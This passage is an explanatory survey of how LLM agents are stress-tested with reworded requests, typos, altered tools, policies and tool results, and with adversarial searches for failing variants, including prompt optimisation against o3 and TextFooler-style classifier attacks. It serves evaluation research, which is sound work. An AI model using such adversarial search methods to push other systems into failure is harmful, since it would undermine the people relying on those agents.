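Both generators were bad at switching sentences between active and passive voice. They often rearranged a sentence without changing its voice, or swapped in synonyms. When asked for synonyms, they sometimes picked words that don't fit, as when DeepSeek wrote that a family with "young offspring needed a novel lodger". So a label such as "voice change" describes what the tester asked for, and may not describe the text the generator produced.

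Chataigner and colleagues filtered the candidates automatically and kept the first one that passed, or the original text if none did. They then tested nine small open models on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. For comparison, they had the same generators write free paraphrases, asking only for different paraphrases of the sentence.

The two kinds of paraphrase had similarly small effects on average, and neither moved average accuracy on BBQ by more than 1.76% of its original value. The effects were larger for some paraphrase types and question topics. With Gemma 3 12B, the best of the nine models, voice changes lowered accuracy by 7.34% on BBQ's questions about disability but raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. Free paraphrases changed accuracy on the same topics by −3.49% and +0.22%. In one example, two people enter a lawyer's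 office, one of them in a wheelchair, and the question is who could not understand the discussion. The text doesn't give the answer, and Gemma correctly answered that it couldn't tell. When the wording was changed so that the office "was entered by two people", Gemma chose the man in the wheelchair.

This is a good argument for separating types, but the numbers are shaky. The opposite effects on BBQ come from voice changes, the type the filter handled worst. In the sample that people judged, fewer than half of the voice changes that the filter accepted were valid. Some of the other "voice changes" in the test were originals, used because no candidate had passed the filter. The paper reports significance tests for each benchmark as a whole but not for individual topics. Voice changes cut Gemma's accuracy on abstract algebra in MMLU by nearly 12%, but none of the five types had a significant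 effect on MMLU overall.

A less obvious weakness of free paraphrasing is that the generator favors certain kinds of rewrite. When Chataigner and colleagues sorted the free paraphrases by type, most counted as formal rewrites or synonym swaps, and very few as preposition changes. Their sorting rules accept too much, so the proportions are rough. Still, a tester who asks for paraphrases without specifying a type may be testing the agent on formal English when its users write very differently.

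Other researchers classify the changes differently. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* separates lexical from structural rewrites of robot instructions. A lexical rewrite turns "pick up the black bowl" into "retrieve the black bowl". A structural rewrite turns the command into a statement that there is a black bowl "and its new spot is on the plate". Lacalamita (2026) made separate grammatical, typographical and dialect variants for film recommendations and a test of privacy bias, and found that the grammatical rewrites hardly changed the models' output.

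Testers can use free paraphrases to get one overall figure for the effect of rewording. To trace a failure to its cause, they need controlled paraphrases, and they have to check each one for edits beyond the permitted type.

### Typing errors from code and from models

A tester can produce typing errors without a language model. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research with 68 operations in 11 families. Most are ordinary code that can drop apostrophes, split or merge words, stretch "so" into "sooo", change capitals, reformat dates or add blank lines around a text. Some operations call a language model, including those for lexical and syntactic paraphrasing, changing the register, and translating the text into another language and back.

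Two of its operations add typos and can be compared directly. "Realistic_typos" uses code to imitate slips on neighbouring keys, swapped letters, common misspellings and missed spaces, while "Typo_paraphrase" asks a model to rewrite the text with the errors a person might make.

Adding errors with code gives the tester more control than prompting a model to add them. Each call applies one operation, so the tester knows what kind of edit produced the variant. But code can garble the only order number Mei Davis gives, which may make the task impossible, so the tester has to mark such text as off limits. A model can follow an instruction to leave the order number alone, but it may also tidy up the rest of the sentence while adding the errors.

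Edits made by code are also far easier to reproduce. Given the same text, operation, settings and seed (a number that fixes the random choices), the code returns the same output every time. Tran confirmed this by running the code-based operations repeatedly with five different seeds. He doesn't guarantee it for the model-based operations, so testers have to store the text those produce. If two studies use the same tool, "typos" can also mean the same edit in both, which is rare when every team writes its own tool.

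Realistic typos are harder to produce with code than with a language model. "Realistic_typos" turned "What best describes skin?" into "Whaft best describeSS skin?", and a tested model changed its answer from "flexible" to "brittle". Few people would send "Whaft" without noticing, and even fewer would send "describeSS". A language model can put errors where people tend to make them and combine them with abbreviations and dropped words, without changing what the request means. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, a judge model compared 50 texts containing model-written typos with their originals. It gave them an average of 4.94 out of 5 for equivalence and found no change of intent in any of them. These results suggest that the typos preserved meaning, but they don't show that the typos look human.

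Using code to make the edits does not guarantee that the meaning survives either. Tran used a judge model to compare six input texts with their variants. The model rated the meaning as unchanged in every case for edits to layout, surface conventions and padding, but in only 74% of cases for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. One word-level edit, which swaps commonly confused words, lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions by only 0.85 percentage points, but changed about fifty answers on each tested model. The drop in accuracy was small because some wrong answers became right while some right answers became wrong.

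A tester can also combine the two approaches by having a model write a paraphrase, storing it, and then adding typing errors with code and a recorded seed. The tester must record the order of the steps too, since the same operations in a different order can give a different text.

### What generators get wrong

The paraphrasing fault that matters most for agents is losing or altering a constraint, and changing a single verb can do it. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, one candidate paraphrase used "drop" for an object that the robot should have placed carefully. A numerical measure of similarity scored the two instructions at 0.93 out of 1, and only the judge model flagged the problem. The judge made 115 of the 118 rejections in that study.

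Simple rules catch some of these errors. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* compares the numbers in the original and the paraphrase and tries again if they differ. Applied to GPT-4o's flight requests, this rule would accept the better paraphrase and reject the faulty one with "a few bags with me", but only because the faulty one happens to write "three" where the original has "3". Comparing numbers can't detect that the paraphrase turned a preference into a requirement.

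Even a carefully made set of paraphrases will contain a few errors. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators compared 328 paraphrased agent instructions with their originals and found that 319 kept the meaning of the task. The researchers deliberately kept the other nine in the benchmark. A tester who does this should at least report results both with and without them.

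Generators also add information. A capable model can often answer the question it is rewording and may include a hint as background, as GPT-4o did when it named Paris in the Eiffel Tower question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) asks models to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, so it tells the generator to conceal the outcome and then rejects any wording that hints at it. An agent tester could similarly list intermediate results, such as "Paris" or "$54.04", that must not appear in the variant unless they were in the original.

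Sometimes the generator answers the request instead of rewriting it, an easy mistake because the original is itself an instruction. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness* tells its generator to output only the rewritten question, without commentary, and *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tells it to keep questions as questions. Checking for a question mark helps with exam questions but not with requests like "Cancel my order". The generator can also change what is being asked. One of Tran's examples rewrites "What is the capital of France" as a sentence that begins "Why did the capital of France". The judge model passed this rewrite, although it is hard to see how any sentence with that beginning could ask for the same thing.

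When asked for up to five preposition changes, GPT-4o returned 1.2 on average and DeepSeek returned 3.3, although a smaller share of DeepSeek's were valid. The candidates also need to differ from one another, because five near-copies give the tester little more information than one. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* therefore measures how many words and phrases the candidates share, and accepts only sets with little overlap.

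Prompting for variety can make paraphrases hard to understand. *SPARTA* (2025), which paraphrases instructions for image-analysis models, found that some paraphrases became so long or abstract that they read like riddles, but judge models often accepted them. An agent's failure on such a paraphrase is not evidence that it is sensitive to ordinary rewording.

Language models rarely refuse to rewrite ordinary material. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, the generator refused 31 of 53,966 questions, mostly because explicit language or other content set off its safety rules. Refusals are likely to be more common in tests that deal with abuse, crime or medicine, where the lost items are the ones the tester cares about. Replacing a refused variant with the original, as AUGMENT does when no candidate passes, keeps the set complete but makes the agent look more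 robust, because those inputs haven't changed. It is safer to leave such items out of the comparison and report how many there were.

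## Altering the agent's tools, policies and context

Besides Mei Davis's message, the agent reads the shop's policy, tool descriptions and order records, and misreading any of these can also change the result. Suppose the shop renames a field in its order records and the agent mistakes the list price for the price she paid. It calculates the wrong savings, recommends the exchange, gets her approval and processes it. Each step after the misreading is reasonable given the one before. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent cannot correct the mistake.

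In long tasks, an agent often makes its first error early, but the symptoms appear much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents in which this pattern was typical. A tester who sees only the wrong final result may blame the wrong step. Altering one input at a time at least shows which input introduced the error.

### Four inputs and three types of change

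*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) separately alters four inputs: the user's request, the procedures that govern the task, the context from earlier conversations or memory, and the tool contract, which covers the tools' names, descriptions and arguments. It uses three types of change. "Missing" removes information the task needs, "redundant" adds irrelevant material, and "incorrect" replaces valid information with something false or incompatible. The table paraphrases the paper's examples for a coding task.

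| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Leave out how long to keep cached data | Add an earlier request about something else | Name the "release" branch instead of "main" |
| Procedure | Leave out a required approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Say to merge before testing |
| Context | Drop an earlier error report | Carry over talk about another project | Attribute a setting to the wrong module |
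| Tool contract | Hide a required argument | List the same operation under several names | Advertise "search-code" when the server has "search_code" |

The wrong branch name is a doubtful example. If nothing else mentions "main", an agent that uses "release" has done what the user asked.

A four-step pipeline produces the variants. First, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the original task and selects an input and a type of change that suit it. In the experiment, every task received all twelve combinations, so this step involved little selection.

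Next, a generator edits the chosen input, using demonstrations and a list of permitted edits. The permitted edits for a request include removing the answer format, adding a recognisable typo and opening with at least 300 words of backstory. The generator must write as the original author would, keep every number and date, and give no hint that anything has changed.

The third step adapts the grading. Most variants keep the benchmark's own grader, which checks the final answer or state. If the edit removed something the agent needs, the pipeline adds a note that the agent must ask for it, and the user simulator then supplies it.

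Finally, a second model that did not write the variant checks that only the intended input changed, that the goal and correct answer are the same, that some route to the answer remains, and that the task still runs. The pipeline rejects any variant that fails a check and generates a new one. The paper reports neither a rejection rate nor a human check of the accepted variants, so the evidence that they can be solved is largely this model's judgement.

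In one adapted task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The answer is (X − Y) × Z, where X is the buyer's value as a multiple of its earnings, Y is the multiple it pays for the target company, and Z is the target's earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = $466 million, the answer is $5,871.6 million. The variant deletes X from a plan in the earlier conversation. The correct answer stays the same, but the agent is now supposed to request the missing multiple. The tested agent instead multiplied 4.5 by $466 million and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds.

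The missing multiple also appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. An agent could legitimately find it there, so the grader must accept the right answer whether or not the agent asked for the multiple. APEX-Agents, the benchmark this task comes from, has no earlier conversations, so the generator invented one and then deleted the multiple from it. If the original run did not include the invented conversation, the two runs differ in more than the missing multiple.

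### Results for ten models

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across many software applications, and marks each task pass or fail. Each model attempted every original task and each of its twelve variants once. The losses in the table are percentages of the score on the original tasks.

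| Model | APEX-Agents: originals | Variants | Loss | Toolathlon: originals | Variants | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
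| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The models lost an average of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon. The average relative loss is larger on Toolathlon only because their original scores there were lower.

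The most damaging change also depended on the benchmark, judging by the five models with detailed scores on both. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures did the most harm of the four inputs, and redundant information did the most harm of the three types of change. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did far more harm than any other combination of input and change. A likely reason is that a fact missing from a procedure or an old conversation may still be in the files, but the user may have to supply a fact missing from the request.

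Even when an agent succeeds on a variant, it can use more tokens (the units of text that models process). Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average on variants than on originals, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Median token use hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for most of the increase. In one APEX-Agents run that the paper traces, misleading notes mentioned a tool that didn't exist but also included an instruction to check the real tool list. The agent guessed argument formats instead of checking the list, and needed six steps to make a call that had taken two in the original run.

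### What 25 tasks can show

Only 25 Toolathlon tasks were used, so each one solved adds four percentage points to a model's score. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1% on the variants, but GLM-5.2 solved four of the originals and Qwen3.8-Max solved three. Because of that one task, GLM-5.2's relative loss was 55.6% and Qwen3.8-Max's was 40.8%. For each of the three models that solved eight originals, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar tasks it would solve is about 17% to 52%.

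Comparing each variant with its own original removes some of this uncertainty, because both share the difficulty of the task. But each model ran each original only once, and agents vary from run to run. Suppose a model solves ten of the 25 tasks half the time, and always or never solves the rest. Chance alone would give its score on the originals a standard deviation of about 6 points, nearly as much as the average Toolathlon loss. Averaging over ten such models reduces this to about 2 points. The average loss is therefore probably real for these tasks, but most of the ranking on Toolathlon could be chance. Some gaps on APEX-Agents are too wide to be chance, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall of 41 points against 3.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

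The Toolathlon tasks are the 25 of 79 for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they are not a random sample either. This selection probably favours shorter tasks, where an early mistake has less time to affect later steps.

Xu and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that which input is altered matters more than how it is altered. They correlated the losses that different kinds of variant caused on the same tasks. The correlation averaged 0.45 between kinds that altered the same input, 0.37 between kinds that made the same type of change, and 0.39 between kinds that shared neither. The confidence interval for the difference between the first two averages starts at zero.

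DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected the edits and was then tested on them, which could have given it an advantage. Its relative loss was the second smallest on APEX-Agents but close to average on Toolathlon, so it is unclear from the scores whether it had one. Rebuilding some of the variants with a different model would be a better check.

### Scepticism and tolerance

To find out why agents failed, Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases they identified in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the original and failed the variant. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it reported a problem and gave up. It never suggested that an input had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

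This audit can't show how often agents notice bad information, because it sampled only failures, and an agent that noticed and recovered would have passed. With one run each, some of the 30 failures may also be due to chance. Only ten come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points, equivalent to about 120 full successes in 300 runs. Lost partial credit may account for much of the difference between ten and 120, but the audit leaves most of the fall unexplained.

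False information tests whether an agent can doubt a source and check another, which is a different ability from recognising that a reworded message asks for the same thing as the original. An agent that doubted everything might do well with false information and still annoy Mei Davis by questioning a harmless rewording.

The "incorrect" type mixes tests of tolerance and scepticism. The paper defines it as false or incompatible content, but instructs the generator to make spelling, naming or configuration errors that don't change the answer. A misspelt tool name mostly tests tolerance, while a false claim about which files a tool can read tests scepticism, so a tester should report the two separately.

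Whether the agent should have been sceptical is sometimes unclear. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a company's profit guidance required an additional filing with the US securities regulator. The altered context pointed it to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. The agent read a draft legal memo, missed the final version and the relevant precedent, and gave the wrong answer. A new employee might have made the same mistake if their manager had told them where to look.

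A tester who puts two sources in conflict must decide which one takes priority. In τ-bench, the written policy takes priority. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies conflicts between a user's stored memories and a written procedure when neither has priority. Because there is no correct end state to grade against, it measures which source the agent favours.

*PolicyBank* (2026) uses τ-bench tasks whose stored answers contradict the written policy. It treats each stored answer as the company's real requirement and the written policy as flawed, which turns a benchmark error into a test of adapting to a policy update. The test is fair only if the agent has some way to learn about the update. Changing the policy text is simpler. For example, if the shop's new policy allowed Mei Davis both a return and an exchange, the expected database would contain both.

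### Variants that require a question

*LHAW* runs agents several times on each shortened request to find out whether they need to ask a clarifying question. It classes the request as outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the outcomes vary, and benign if every run succeeds. Sometimes all the runs fail in the same way because the shortened request is a complete task of its own. For example, "Find me all users" is a complete request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. *LHAW* uses a judge model to find such cases and discards them.

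On 100 shortened tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% when it could not ask the user questions and 78% when it could. A task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The 47% partly reflects how the tasks were selected, since half were tasks that agents had failed in every trial run. The improvement is more informative because both figures come from the same shortened tasks.

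Models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On a set of software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Questions also take the user's time. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions instead of 186, and asking raised its partial-progress score by 16.7 points instead of 23.3. A test that rewards only the final result would favour an agent that asks about everything. HiL-Bench, another benchmark, penalises both needless questions and failures to ask, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

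### Format changes that code can check

A program can do much of the checking for changes of format. In their airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues rename "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and turn "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". When the agent calls a tool with a renamed parameter, the program restores the old name before running the call, so the database works as before. On GAIA, the same test also edits the question, for example by putting it in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you", so the GAIA score doesn't only measure robustness to changes in the agent's surroundings.

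An exact conversion can still produce ambiguous text. The airline test can also switch dates to the US format, and an agent that doesn't know this could read 04/05/2026 as 4 May instead of 5 April.

In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) make larger changes to the tools, such as merging several into one or splitting one into several. For each task, a program runs the reference solution through the new tools and accepts the variant only if this reproduces the original actions. Across eleven models, success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the version of the tools. Merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered the success rates of the nine open models by a median of 19 points, while splitting tools did little harm. The scores of the two closed models varied by 32 points.

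These effects are much larger than those of the Princeton test, which mostly changed names and formatting. In some of the new versions, the agent also needs several calls to reach an end state that used to take one. For example, it may have to open a transaction, enter the arguments one at a time and then commit.

Testers have to run the tools to check that they are equivalent, because identical calls can have different effects. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of a server that lets agents use GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent can create a repository in either version by giving only a name, but version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private.

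Adding a tool changes more than a task's format. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks. Its accuracy fell by 0.7 points when parameters were renamed, by 1.3 when the tool descriptions contained outdated examples, and by 4.7 when one extra tool with a similar description was added. Each original task offered only one tool, so the extra one made the model choose between tools, which the original did not test. Grading also counted some harmless mismatches as failures, such as "the office" for "Office". In runs with three other models, the researchers inspected 13 failures that their repair method had not fixed, and 11 were mismatches of this kind.

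Xu and colleagues found a different ranking of harms with Hunyuan-3-High. Rewritten tool descriptions lowered its score by 21.1 points, while added tools lowered it by only 4.3. These are net losses of four tasks in 19 and one in 23, so they are weak evidence. A false description is worse than an outdated example, but even a faithful paraphrase can mislead. In one case from *AgentRobustBench*, a model interpreted a reworded description as ruling out a filtering step it needed, and gave up.

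### When the tool's result is altered

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests a single tool call at a time. Altered tool results lowered success the most. On average, seven models solved 97.9% of the unaltered tasks, 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with faults such as timeouts, and 45.5% with altered results. They solved only 14.2% when the alteration removed evidence from the result.

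Many of the heavily altered variants may have been impossible to solve. An annotator examined 60 altered results, 20 at each level of alteration, and could recover at least part of the answer from all of the lightly altered ones, 14 of the moderately altered ones and 7 of the heavily altered ones. The paper concludes that the failures reflect a weakness in the models and not unrecoverable tasks. This is hard to accept for the heavy alterations, where only one of 48 variants was solved by any model. The models could also use the request, which the annotator was told to disregard, but that evidently helped them little.

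*ReliabilityBench* can inject tool faults such as outdated data and changed data formats. With a mixture of faults, the success rate of its simpler agent design fell by 7.5%. It tested timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses separately, but not outdated data. Outdated data is the hardest of these faults to grade fairly. If Mei Davis's order record shows an old price and no other tool gives the current one, the agent will quote her the wrong saving however carefully it works.

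## Searching for variants that make the agent fail

A tester can run the agent on some variants, see what went wrong, and ask the generator for more variants like the ones that caused failures. This search shows how badly an agent can perform, while variants written in advance show how it typically performs. The Princeton researchers, who had GPT-4o write their rewordings, and AgentPerturb both produced variants without using agents' failures as a guide.

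### The average and the worst case

Let V(x) be the set of permitted variants of an original x, and let s(x′) be the agent's success rate on one variant x′ over repeated runs. Then:

typical performance = average of s(x′) over variants drawn at random from V(x)

worst case = minimum of s(x′) over all variants in V(x)

Suppose there are 200 ways to word Mei Davis's request, and an agent always succeeds on 196 of them and always fails on the other four. Its average success rate is 98%, but its success rate on the worst wordings is 0%. A tester who draws five wordings at random has about a 90% chance of missing all four that fail. Missing them hardly matters if the shop wants to know how many returns will go wrong next month, but it matters a lot if the shop wants to find and fix the fault, or if a single wrong result would be expensive.

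The worst case is also far more sensitive than the average to a bad variant. If an agent handles every wording correctly, but one of the 200 has accidentally lost the clause about saving the most money, the average falls by at most half a percentage point, while the minimum can fall from 100% to zero.

A search returns the lowest success rate it found. A longer search might have found a lower one, so the result can't prove that an agent is robust.

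### The search loop

The generator proposes variants, the agent runs on them, and the grader scores the results. The tester keeps the variants with the lowest scores and shows them to the generator, often with transcripts of the failed runs, and the generator proposes new ones. If the agent didn't tell Mei Davis both amounts when she asked for them in passing, the generator might bury that request deeper in the message in the next batch. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the scores stop falling.

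The number of times testers can run an agent seriously limits their search. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared two searches that swap words for synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. A greedy search, which changes the most influential words first, queried the classifier 77 times per text on average. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and recombines them, needed about 3,200 queries. A small classifier can answer that many queries quickly, but few testers can run 3,200 customer-service conversations to find one bad wording. Testers of agents therefore tend to search for something reusable across tasks, such as a prompt for the generator or a personality for the user simulator.

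### A noise prompt tuned on one agent

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for a prompt. They first went through logs of conversations between users and agents and picked out kinds of noise that were common and disruptive, five of which came from users. In the paper's example, a customer asks exactly how many suitcases her reservation allows.

| User noise | What changes in the example |
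|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | She no longer mentions her reservation or asks for the exact number |
| Inconsistent instructions | She adds that she thinks the answer is either one or three |
| Redundant information | She asks the same question again at the end |
| Topic drift | She also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| Boundary probing | She asks whether she could bring one suitcase too many, or avoid the fee |

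The other five affect tool results, which may be missing, incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with useless fields.

A language model then added this noise to user messages and tool results. The researchers left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only its system prompt. Their objective, in slightly simplified notation, was:

θ* = arg max_θ L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

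Here x is a message or tool result, G is the generator, θ is its system prompt, and A_ref is the reference agent, OpenAI's o3. L measures how much the reference agent's performance drops. They looked for the prompt whose noise lowers o3's performance the most while leaving the tasks solvable. They then kept that prompt fixed and used it to test 24 models, on the theory that noise that disrupts a strong agent will disrupt others too.

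The table gives success rates in percent on τ²-bench and on VitaBench, a benchmark of tasks involving everyday services such as deliveries. The averages cover all 25 rows of the published results, which list some models both with and without extended reasoning.

| | τ²-bench: average | τ²-bench: o3 | VitaBench: average | VitaBench: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 64 | 70 | 41 | 50 |
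| User noise | 56 | 68 | 33 | 44 |
| Tool noise | 42 | 57 | 32 | 46 |

Surprisingly, although the search was aimed at o3, user noise lowered its score by only 2 points on τ²-bench and 6 on VitaBench. On τ²-bench, it lost a smaller share of its original score than any other model under both kinds of noise. Perhaps o3 is unusually robust, or the solvability constraint ruled out most of what would have hurt it, or the search was weak. Wang and colleagues don't report how much an unoptimised prompt would have lowered scores, so it is unclear what the search added. The results are better read as performance under fairly harsh noise than as a worst case.

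Some of the detailed results are also odd. On retail tasks, o3's score fell from 80% to between 62% and 75%, depending on the type of user noise, but on delivery tasks redundant information raised its score from 39% to 56%. On airline tasks, each of the 16 models listed had the same score with boundary probing as with no noise, to a tenth of a percentage point. The paper describes contradictory instructions as the most damaging user noise and ambiguity as mild, but on retail tasks ambiguity lowered every model's score the most. The broad pattern in the table above is probably sound, but the finer comparisons between noise types are doubtful.

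The larger problem is that the formula requires tasks to remain solvable, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers checked this. In one example, a tool reports a first-class reservation with three bags when the real one is in economy with one bag. As with the outdated price in Mei Davis's order record, this is a fair test only if the agent can find the true details elsewhere. Service failures hurt performance most of all the types of tool noise, but whether that is the agent's fault depends on whether a retry would have worked.

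### Why a search favours invalid variants

Suppose 5% of a generator's variants are invalid, and an agent fails on 90% of the invalid ones and 10% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 variants, the 50 invalid ones produce 45 failures and the 950 valid ones produce 95. Invalid variants therefore account for 45 of the 140 failures, or about 32%. In general, if p is the share of invalid variants, a is the failure rate on them and b is the failure rate on valid ones:

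share of failures from invalid variants = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

False alarms raise the measured failure rate from 10% to 14%, which is tolerable if the tester only wants the average. But they make up nearly a third of the recorded failures, which is a bigger problem if the tester wants to collect those failures.

Repeating the loop further increases the share of invalid variants. If each new variant is valid or invalid like the one it came from, and the failure rates stay the same, each round multiplies the ratio of invalid to valid variants by nine, because agents fail nine times as often on the invalid ones. The invalid share of the kept variants is 32% after one round, 81% after two and 97% after three. A real search also finds valid variants that cause more failures, which slows the increase, but any search that rewards failure will drift toward invalid variants unless something stops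 it.

A good enough validity check can stop the ratio of invalid to valid variants from growing. If the check removes a share c of the invalid variants in each round and no valid ones, the ratio changes by a factor of 9(1 − c) per round, so it stops growing only if c is at least 8/9, or about 89%. That share may fall as the search continues, because the invalid variants that survive are the ones the check misses, and the generator then produces more like them. A check that works well on ordinary paraphrases may therefore work much less well on the output of a search.

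A search also picks out variants that failed by chance. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time however the request is worded. If a tester tries 20 rewordings once each, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The tester will almost always find a wording that seems damaging, even though none is. To catch this mistake, the tester can rerun the chosen variants and count only the new runs.

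### What happened with text classifiers

Researchers who attacked text classifiers encountered invalid variants years before anyone tested agents this way. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler, the greedy synonym search mentioned above. It turned a review in which the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one in which they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although most readers would probably also call the rewritten review negative.

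They surveyed people to find out how similar two words, or two sentences, had to be for readers to generally agree that they meant the same thing. They then ran the same search with those minimums and a grammar checker. The table shows the percentage of texts on which TextFooler fooled BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained as a classifier.

| Texts | Original limits | Limits matched to human judgement |
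|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The choice of search method mattered far less than the strictness of the limits. On single sentences from film reviews, the genetic algorithm beat the greedy search by 95.0% to 91.1% under the original limits and by 12.0% to 10.6% under the stricter ones. The greedy search had looked better in earlier publications only because it ran under looser limits. Two robustness studies of agents could easily differ for the same reason if only one lets its generator turn preferences into requirements.

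Strict limits block good variants along with bad ones, so these figures don't show that most of the original successes were invalid. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) measured validity more directly in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. Five annotators read samples of the successful attacks, usually 100 per setting, and the researchers calculated a "real" success rate that counts only attacks that kept the original meaning. By this measure, TextFooler's success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5% on sentences from film reviews and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp reviews, where the annotators' judgments imply that only about 8% of the apparent successes were valid.

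TextFooler checked meaning with a model that scores the similarity of two sentences. But that model gave "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". A search for rewrites that change a classifier's verdict will find such errors. With the stricter limits from Morris and colleagues and a different similarity model, the success rate on film-review sentences was only 5.7%, and it was still 5.1% after human review, so most of the few failures were real.

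In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) compared six attacks on sentiment classifiers at matched levels of damage. In general, the more an attack lowered accuracy, the less fluent its texts were and the less of the original content they kept. The researchers concluded that the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the text. But for two of the three attacks tested with human evaluators, the evaluators' judgments matched the original sentiment more often at the more damaging setting.

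They also tried the altered texts on a classifier that the attacks had not targeted. TextFooler, the best attack by most of their measures, was the least effective there, apparently because it changed just enough words to push a text over the targeted classifier's decision boundary. This is reason to doubt that variants tuned on one agent will expose another's weaknesses. Tuning a test set on a single agent can also make that agent look worse than its rivals, although o3's results show that this doesn't always happen.

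Some failures remain after human review. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied 14 attacks to tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and used crowd workers to check the results. The language models of the time still did badly on the examples that passed. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were real, but it doesn't show how common they were, because the examples were designed to cause mistakes.

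### Searches that check their own variants

Several methods from 2026 build the validity check into the search. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small classifiers of film reviews, news and software issues. They hid each word to see which one influenced the classifier most. They then had a language model remove or weaken that word, or insert a distracting one. The same model had to label whether its variant preserved the meaning and the grammar. Two further models filtered the results. The first estimated whether the original and the variant imply each other, and the second measured whether the variant had become less natural.

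The filters changed which method looked best. On film reviews, deleting the most influential word changed the answer of DistilBERT, one of the tested classifiers, in 17.57% of cases. Having the language model rewrite the text to remove or weaken that word changed the answer in 7.10%. After filtering, deletion produced usable failures in 1.71% of cases and the language model in 2.54%.

Human reviewers judged that 179 of the 189 sampled variants accepted by the meaning filter (94.7%) kept the correct label. They judged that 66 of the 108 rejected variants also kept it, so the filter discards many valid tests. The fall from 17.57% to 1.71% therefore overstates how many failures were false.

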